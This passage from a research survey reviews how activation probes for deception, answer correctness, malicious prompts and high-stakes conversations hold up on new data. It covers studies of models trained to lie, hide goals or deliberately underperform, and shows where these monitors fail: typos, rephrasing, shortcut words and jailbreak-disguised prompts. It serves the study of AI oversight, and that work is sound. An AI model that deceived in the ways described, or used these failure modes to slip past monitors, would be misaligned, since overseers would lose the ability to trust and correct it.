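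Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 at predicting the truth on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. Its score still shows that the model had not erased the truth from its activations, so erasure can't explain the first probe's low score.

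Testing on more ally trials wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A similar reversal appears on a public benchmark. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-24B with examples of direct lies, then tested them on cases where the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, although it has answered questions on the subject correctly elsewhere. Five probe designs, including one based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions, scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths tested. At the default threshold, the ordinary linear probe caught at most 1% of these lies. The activations did contain the information needed to detect them, since a probe trained on half of this dataset,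 reading the activations after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that such denials are entangled with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. But the size of the reversal depends on the model. On Gemma-2-27B, with a somewhat different training mix, the same five designs scored between 0.35 and 0.54.

### Changes of topic and changes of format

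Probes seem to hold up well when only the topic changes. In *Rift* (2026), Nyoma trained each probe on a small Qwen model's honest and dishonest answers about one field (geography, science or history), with 12 facts per field. Every probe scored 1.0 on the other two fields. But all the lies followed the same template, and Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned that template.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) also changed the format between training and testing. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with identical factual statements that followed either "You are an honest AI assistant" or "You are a deceptive AI assistant". The best probe scored 0.992 on a test set built the same way, where honest and deceptive examples differ only in their instructions. No probe scored above 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where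 the instructions are identical and the answers differ. An earlier probe of this type scored 0.964 on those scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may account for part of the drop.

A probe's performance also depends heavily on the wording of the training instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

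They then tested whether different lies need different probes. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe averaged 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721, and picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset where a role or social pressure pushes the model to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

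The 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the test results. To check how much of the advantage was real, they chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first again 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets, each made for one type of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where chance would give about 3. Specialization helps, but even the specialized probes scored far below probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

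Transfer can also be better in one direction than the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

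The gap was far wider for probes that also had to name the type of lie. After training on instructed lies, they recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies matters more in practice than the reverse, because instructed lies are easy to collect and a deployed model would usually lie without instructions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect instructed lies. Labeling errors may also contribute, because a language model labeled the spontaneous answers and agreed with a human rater only 82% to 85% of the time.

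### How to establish that a model lied

All these tests depend on labels, and a lie is harder to label than a false statement because, under the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. The evaluator therefore needs evidence of what the model believes, and that evidence can't come from the probe being tested. In the sycophancy dataset, a model that gives up its answer after a professor disagrees may be lying to please or may have changed its mind.

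In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence that a model knows its statement is false. The conversation may establish the fact, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports. The model may reliably give a different answer once the evaluator removes the pressure to lie. Finally, the model's training may have required it to learn the fact. They call a falsehood "contextual" if the first kind of evidence applies and "introspective" otherwise. Nobody can identify an introspective falsehood from the transcript alone, because one model may be lying when it gives a denial that another model would give honestly.

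Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many earlier tests may have had unreliable labels. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. For most of the families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly concealing. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender, for example, might have learned only to produce the denial.

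Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, each with a hidden behavior that it discusses in its private reasoning but denies in its answers. They kept only the lies for which the reasoning showed the belief that the answer contradicted. They also checked whether the beliefs affected unrelated tasks, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained to believe that the user had a particular gender acted on that belief in 60% to 78% of such cases, depending on the base model, compared with 49% for the best earlier model.

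Two kinds of probe that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The balanced accuracy of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, meaning the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 (0.5 is chance). For a probe that reads the model's activations as the model answers "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers trained new probes for each model, so the drop didn't come from reusing probes trained on a different model.

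AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so much of its loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. In earlier work, a well-known deception probe had a reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the recall to 73.2%.

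Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verifying beliefs this way is partly circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect. It excludes lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning.

A probe for false statements also has nothing to detect when a model deceives without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead this way.

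### One general direction or many specific ones

Researchers disagree about why probes fail to transfer. Some think models represent different kinds of lie along different directions, so no single probe can cover them all. Others think there is a general direction, but a probe trained on narrow data misses it because some feature specific to the training set separates the examples just as well.

Joint training can succeed whether or not different kinds of lie share a general direction, although its success is often taken as evidence that they do. Suppose factual falsehoods shift activations along one direction and sycophantic lies shift them along another, perpendicular to the first. A probe trained only on factual falsehoods ignores the second direction and scores at chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on both can detect both by adding the two directions, even though they are unrelated.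 It would still miss a third kind of lie that shifts activations along a third perpendicular direction. A better test is whether training on many kinds of lie improves detection of kinds left out of the training data.

*Telling FIBS* comes closest to such a test. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half honest and half containing falsehoods, mainly contextual ones. They trained four probe designs on these transcripts, ranging from linear classifiers to a small transformer that reads six layers, and then tested them on introspective falsehoods. When models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, all four designs separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The probes also detected sabotage by AI agents well.

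The hardest test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The transformer probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when someone just asks about it. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. They may be right, but a probe is hard to evaluate if its failures are treated as evidence that the labels are wrong.

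These results show that a broadly trained probe can detect unfamiliar kinds of lie, but not necessarily with a single direction, because the transformer probe can combine many. Asking each of the eight models whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well. The relative probability of "Yes" and "No" as the answer gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe.

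Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer more direct evidence that narrow training misses a shared signal in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They split the training activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and asked a language model which ones seemed to represent deception in general. Probes restricted to those components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an oracle on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on a dataset about deliberate underperformance. The narrow training data thus contained a signal that transfers, but ordinary training gave too much weight to features specific to that data.

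A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a related hypothesis that probes learn the wrong features when the model didn't write the training lies itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because other models or people wrote almost all of the *Telling FIBS* transcripts.

Moustafa and colleagues' results are evidence for many directions. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best score on any of their four test sets, and it gave the worst average at the shallower of the two layers. But they drew only 1,000 examples from their collection of lies, so this doesn't contradict Hollinsworth and colleagues' success with far more data. Natarajan and colleagues' specialized probes also support separate directions, though fewer than 16, because six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave scores with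 correlations of 0.84 to 0.97.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that models have several general truth directions as well as many specific ones. The researchers trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions they found were perpendicular to one another, and each worked well across the datasets. After deleting these and others shared by several datasets, the researchers could still train probes that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the rest. The arrangement of these general and specific directions can change when developers train a base model into a chat assistant.

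The general directions may be more useful for detecting lies than for explaining them. When the researchers added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general one slightly reduced it. Jayabahu found something similar in the game with allies and rivals. One direction identified the secret bit perfectly, but pushing the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

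## Experiments on harm and uncertainty probes with new tasks and noisy text

Probes for other properties have the same problem as truth probes. These include probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, whether a request is malicious, or whether a conversation could lead to serious harm. Nearly all of them do well on new examples from their training datasets, but their results on other datasets range from useless to good.

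### Predicting whether an answer is correct

An uncertainty probe uses a model's activations to estimate how reliable the model's answer is. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, surveyed earlier tests of such probes and found no two papers that used the same combination of new datasets. They then trained more than 2,000 probes on question answering and summarization under five conditions, ranging from matched training and test data to training on a single dataset from a different task. They used 1,800 training examples for every probe, so the amount of data can't explain differences between the conditions.

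Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They discard answers in order, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and track the average quality of the rest. A PRR of 1 means the probe put the answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it did no better than a random order. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with the probe design that transferred best overall, a small neural network applied to middle-layer activations. The last row uses the probability the model gave to its own answer instead of a probe.

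| Training data | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mixture of other datasets from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (the model's own probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, only one of eleven probe configurations beat the model's own probability in any condition where the data changed. That probe was a hybrid that also used the model's probability, and it did better by 0.02 on only one of the two models. Performance before the shift was a poor guide to performance after it. One attention-based probe scored 0.63 on its own dataset but −0.36 after training on a single dataset from a different task.

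On long answers, neither method worked under shift. This result depends partly on the grading, which used an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the long answers instead, the same probe scored between 0.08 and 0.14 under shift. The two grading methods seem to use different standards for a correct long answer. A probe trained on the language model's grades scored −0.08 against the automatic measure, even on the dataset it was trained for.

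Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately did well, so the activations still contained the information the probes needed. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. They also built a method that relies more on the model's own probability the further an input lies from the training data. On short answers in the three most distant conditions, this method scored 0.57, the same as the probability alone, so the probe did not improve the score.

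In Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari's *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe did beat the model's confidence. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight tasks and adds some distracting text, and the model has to give the task paired with one of the nouns. The probe predicts the right task rather than directly estimating whether the model is correct, and the researchers compare its prediction with the model's answer. The reliability score is the probe's confidence if the two agree and the negative of that confidence if they disagree.

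Ravulapalli and colleagues then changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or its amount. Across six models, the score's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was on average 0.100 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The score did better for every model under each of the three changes, and for five of the six with two changes at once.

The comparison between probe and answer is essential, because the probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's in tests without any shift. The entropy of the model's predictions, another measure of its own uncertainty, came within 0.025 of the combined score, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An advantage of 0.100 doesn't show that the probe's performance stayed constant, because the model's confidence may have become less informative too. The shifts were also milder than those in Stacey and colleagues'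 tests, since the new prompts followed the same artificial format and had one-word answers.

### Detecting malicious requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one set of malicious prompts and one set of benign prompts. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sets was above 98%. They then ran 28 tests, covering seven models, on two other collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes flagged at most 43% of the requests in any test, and less than 1% in four of them.

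These numbers come from a fixed threshold, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because one probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench but about 10% of the requests in Dolly, a benign dataset also absent from its training data. Sentence form is a likely reason, since the malicious training prompts were questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like the benign training set, consist mostly of commands.

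Wang and colleagues tested how phrasing affects the probes by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless sentences without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most about 17%. Individual words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming vocabulary.

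When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes had learned something simpler, since even probes on first-layer activations, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% accuracy on the training datasets.

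Such shortcuts may not explain failures in general. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin that found a gap of 0.08 to 0.16 in AUROC between new examples and new datasets. Dataset-specific SAE features did not account for that gap.

David and Fomin's own experiment suggests that the signal may be present but scattered. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. Average AUROC on datasets left out of training rose by about 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 for Gemma-4-12B, but by less than 0.01 for Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". In Gemma, the instruction made the directions separating malicious from benign prompts more similar across datasets.

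### Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on the training datasets, and most exceeded 95%. Because word counts do almost as well, a probe's 98% accuracy on the same data is weak evidence that it detects harm.

This comparison, called a text-only baseline, is easy to run. Tsatsos turned each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number is higher if the word appears often in the prompt, and lower if it is common across prompts. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, just as a probe learns one for each coordinate of an activation. Tsatsos also tried using prompt length alone and short sequences of characters, which worked best.

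*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the text classifier and a classifier that always guesses the most common label. By this standard, some high-scoring probes provide little evidence. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier detected sycophantic answers from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. Probes beat it by only 0.01 to 0.03 on that model, and by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B.

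The gap between a probe and a text classifier can also show when a model computes something. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes were only slightly better than a text classifier trained on the prompt before the model reasoned about the decision, but much better afterwards, which suggests the reasoning added information. Word counts are also weak where meaning depends on how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that they don't capture that "not bad" is praise.

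Two classifiers can reach the same score using different features, so a tie with the text classifier doesn't prove that the probe relies on words. A clear advantage on the training datasets may also fail to transfer to new ones. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) found this in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, which trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from essays in nine collections and seven languages. The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

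The researchers measured agreement with the official proficiency levels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger penalties for larger errors. When the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, the probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline 0.446. When they left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, the probes fell to 0.379 and the baseline to 0.336, so the probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper reports the probes' loss as 37.9%, but the loss calculated from its scores is about 35%.

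Part of that loss may come from differences in how the collections were labeled. Some used several raters, while one assigned each essay the level of the course its writer was attending. A probe that perfectly learned one standard would still make errors under another. Most of the languages also appear in only one collection, so leaving a collection out usually meant testing on an unfamiliar language as well as new topics and a different grading method.

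### Ordinary typing errors

Typing mistakes can also shift inputs without changing the topic or task, though models usually interpret them correctly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance". The model interpreted this as France and answered Paris. But the activation at the end of the message was 44 degrees away from the one for the correctly spelled question, more than the average of about 35 degrees between two different prompts.

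In tests on three models, a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length almost unchanged. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final activation by less than 5 degrees.

A probe that uses only the final activation is vulnerable to errors near the end of a message. David and colleagues trained such a probe to detect malicious prompts, then added an average of 3.3 small errors per message, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Performance fell just as much with a more complex classifier at the same position, so the weakness came from using only the final activation.

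Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points, but they lost more when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. Probes that gave some tokens more weight than others, or picked out the highest scores, lost about 4 points. A probe that averaged all tokens equally lost 17 points, compared with 7 for the probe on the final token.

Adding random typos to the training data raised the final-token probe's recall on the noisy messages to 93.8%. The disturbance fades over later tokens, so David and colleagues got better results by appending about 30 tokens of fixed text to the message and training the probe on the activation at the end of that text. Recall was then 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on noisy ones.

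David and colleagues made the test deliberately severe and don't claim that its mix of errors matches what users type. They cite an earlier estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typos or grammatical errors, but many of those errors will be far from the end of the message. The average loss in everyday use is therefore probably smaller than 12 points.

Testing on a new dataset lowered the probes' performance far more than adding typos did. David and colleagues drew their prompts from 29 public datasets. When they held out one dataset at a time for testing, with no added typos, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. On the held-out datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, the final-token probe had a recall of 39% at a 1% false-positive rate.

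### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report one of the best results on new data in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using only conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural text, including medical notes and discussions of mental health. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute.

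When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for training examples, the results relied too heavily on certain words to signal the stakes. So they had it generate a wide range of situations, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also trained a word-count classifier and removed examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial".

Some giveaway words remained. For example, the probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

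The test was also easier than real use in two ways. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, so the definition of "high-stakes" stayed the same while the text changed. The researchers checked samples by hand and found good agreement. They also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, although a working monitor would have to handle them.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute. Adding just 32 labeled examples from the intended setting to the training data also improved the probes' performance.

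### Why some probes transfer better

The choice of measure explains some of the contrast between successes and failures. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, which counts as a success, had an AUROC above 0.91 and 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The malicious-prompt probes in *Latent Undertow* had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on new datasets, and the simplest one had 39% recall. David and colleagues present these results as a warning. The tasks differ, but the numbers are not far apart. Wang and colleagues' results look much worse partly because they kept the original threshold.

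Diverse training data helps, and the clearest evidence comes from Stacey and colleagues, who held the number of examples constant. On short answers, the middle-layer probe did better when trained on several datasets from a different task than on one dataset from the same task, with a PRR of 0.35 against 0.26 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 against 0.11 on Gemma-2-9B. But malicious-prompt probes trained on 28 datasets still did substantially worse on the dataset left out of training.

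Pooling, or combining activations from many tokens, helped in three of these studies. McKenzie and colleagues' final-token probe was consistently among the worst. In Stacey and colleagues' tests on two models, averaging over the answer's tokens scored almost the same as using its last token on the training dataset, with PRRs of 0.58 and 0.57. After training on a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token scored 0.09. Including the question's tokens in the average reduced the 0.25 to 0.06.

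The evidence on shortcuts is suggestive but less direct. Wang and colleagues' training sets could be separated by wording, and their probes failed badly. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out many giveaway words, and their probes transferred fairly well, but they also used more varied data and a better way of combining tokens. Ravulapalli and colleagues ruled out the simplest shortcuts by pairing nouns and tasks at random in every prompt. They also kept the list of pairs fixed and changed only which noun the question asked about. A probe that detected only which tasks appeared in the prompt would have been right one time in eight, and their probe did better than that on 15 of the 16 models.

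## Experiments on sparse dictionaries with new inputs

In 2025, two groups tested probes limited to a few features of a sparse dictionary, and both found that these sparse probes transferred worse to new data than ordinary probes, which are called dense because they can use every coordinate of an activation. Many probes that fail on new data have learned shortcuts, such as alarming words or the form of a sentence, and a dense probe can pick up many weak shortcuts at once. Some researchers had hoped that if each dictionary feature stood for one clear concept, a sparse probe would learn fewer shortcuts and so transfer better.

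### Sparse probes against dense probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test the probes on new kinds of input, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocuous rewrites.

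The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fit it well and were nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources, but they did clearly worse on the shifted prompts.

To check whether the dictionary had lost relevant information, the researchers also trained dense probes on its reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations. The probes on reconstructions had an AUROC only 0.0018 lower on new prompts from the training sources but 0.048 lower on the shifted prompts, so a test without any shift would have missed almost all of the loss.

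The sparse probes had almost no room to improve on the dense probe, which scored 0.999. The dictionary had also helped the dense probe by exposing a flaw in the training data. While inspecting the dictionary's features, Smith and colleagues found one for question marks that separated the two training datasets, because only the harmless one contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on data with a similar flaw, failed badly on new datasets.

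Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes on 113 datasets and made or borrowed shifted test sets for eight of them. Three were translations, two were harder versions of standard language tests, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The sparse probes used the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Dense logistic regression generally transferred better than the sparse probes.

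In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. By Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, a sparse rule is safe from changes in the features it ignores, but translation changed the one feature this rule used.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in performance on shifted data. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the eight features in the probe and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, much less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the third task needed all eight features. The main problem was therefore that relevant features didn't respond to the new inputs.

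The researchers compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss, the usual measure of dictionary quality, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what such experiments show about dictionaries. Marks argued that they test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might give sparse probes no advantage. Marks thinks it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning experiment comes close to that, but language models chose the features, and the pruning helped only a little. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting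 harmful intent matters in its own right. They also thought the size of the gap suggested that either the dictionary had missed the right concept or harmful intent isn't a single concept.

The evidence from image models is more favorable to dictionaries. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using either a model's raw embeddings or all of the SAE features computed from them. They then tested the classifiers on other kinds of images. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower accuracy was with SAE features than with raw embeddings.

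| Image model | Ordinary photos | New photos | Sketches | Hard photos | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

SAE features helped in only five of Olson and colleagues' twelve shifted tests, and the largest change was a loss of nearly nine points on paintings, cartoons and other art. The researchers still conclude that the features improve generalization, though they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on raw embeddings. Across language and vision, sparse features have not proved more robust than raw activations.

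### Which features a dictionary learns

A dictionary may lack useful features because they were not needed to represent its training data. Smith and colleagues first used dictionaries trained on activations from the chat version of Gemma, but those activations came only from ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not from the model answering in a conversation. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on conversations closed about half of the gap between sparse and dense probes.

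Training new dictionaries entirely on conversations worked about as well as fine-tuning the old ones. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. The kind of text therefore seems to matter more than examples of the exact task, although the researchers warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to reveal smaller effects. Probes on the fine-tuned dictionary's reconstructions still lost 0.039 in AUROC on the shifted prompts, so the choice of text was only part of the problem.

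In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) provide a clearer comparison for images, because they trained dictionaries on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The datasets are ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories, and Open Images, which is more varied. The table gives the share of variance explained for the image model CLIP, with 32 features active at a time.

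| Dictionary's training data | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.694 |
| Open Images | 0.670 | 0.700 |

The dictionary trained on ImageNet explains 0.081 less variance on Open Images than on ImageNet. A dictionary trained on Open Images explains only 0.006 more variance there, so nearly all of the drop comes from Open Images being harder to reconstruct, and retraining would recover very little. On ImageNet, the dictionary trained on Open Images explains 0.105 less variance than the one trained on ImageNet, a loss that training on ImageNet would avoid.

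The same asymmetry appeared for the other two image models that Jacquier and colleagues tested. With 32 active features, training the dictionary on the other dataset lowered the score by about 0.02 to 0.03 on Open Images and 0.10 to 0.15 on ImageNet. This may be partly because ImageNet had 1.28 million training images and Open Images only about 507,000. With 128 active features, the ImageNet dictionary for CLIP scored slightly higher on Open Images than the dictionary trained on Open Images, at 0.825 against 0.810.

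### Measuring faithfulness on new text

Lim and colleagues tested faithfulness directly by removing features and recording the effect on the model's output. They trained one SAE and one transcoder for a middle or late layer of GPT-2 Small, and another pair for Pythia-1.4B. They applied these dictionaries to three kinds of new text: web pages that postdate the models' training data, companies' financial filings, and prompts from HaluEval, a benchmark of questions that tend to make models hallucinate.

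In each test, they replaced the original activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and recorded the model's raw score for a target token, ℓ₀. They then removed the *m* most important features and recorded the new score, ℓ<sub>m</sub>. Finally, they removed every feature to get ℓ<sub>∅</sub>. The share of the effect due to the top features is

(ℓ₀ − ℓ<sub>m</sub>) / |ℓ₀ − ℓ<sub>∅</sub>|.

Normalized comprehensiveness is this value for *m* = 32. Normalized AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) averages the same value over eight choices of *m* from 1 to 128. Suppose the score is 12 with all features, 6 without the top 32, and 4 without any. Comprehensiveness is then (12 − 6)/(12 − 4), or 0.75. It can exceed 1 because some of the remaining features may lower the target token's score. If removing the top 32 lowered the score to 3, comprehensiveness would be 9/8.

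Higher values are meant to indicate more faithful explanations. But the calculation starts from the reconstruction, so a dictionary could score well while leaving out something the model uses. A third measure partly addresses this problem. Lim and colleagues report how much the model's cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, changes when the model runs on the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would not change it.

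To estimate how much a shift worsens a frozen dictionary's performance, we also need its score on text like its training data. Lim and colleagues report these scores in an appendix, using held-out text from each dictionary's training corpus. The table combines them with the results on new text.

| Comprehensiveness of the frozen dictionary | Held-out training corpus | Newer web pages | Financial filings | HaluEval |
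|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia SAE | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |

In seven of the nine comparisons, the frozen dictionary scored higher on the new text than on its own corpus. The only clear loss was for the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval. The comparison is rough because different prompts may be easier or harder to explain, but it gives little support to Lim and colleagues' claim that explanations generally become less faithful under a shift.

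On financial filings, the GPT-2 transcoder's geometric gap, its mismatch with the directions in which activations mainly vary, widened considerably. However, its comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, barely changed.

### Adapting a dictionary

Lim and colleagues compared several ways to adapt a dictionary. Retraining starts again from scratch, while fine-tuning continues the old dictionary's training on the new text, which might damage its features. SAEBoost, proposed in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), avoids this damage by leaving the old dictionary unchanged and training a second one to predict the old one's reconstruction errors on the new text. SAEBoost then adds the two outputs. The second dictionary has no constant offset, so it changes the reconstruction only when at least one of its own features is active.

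FaithfulSAE retrains a dictionary on text that the model generates without a prompt. It aims to cover what the model tends to produce, so it uses no text from the new domain.

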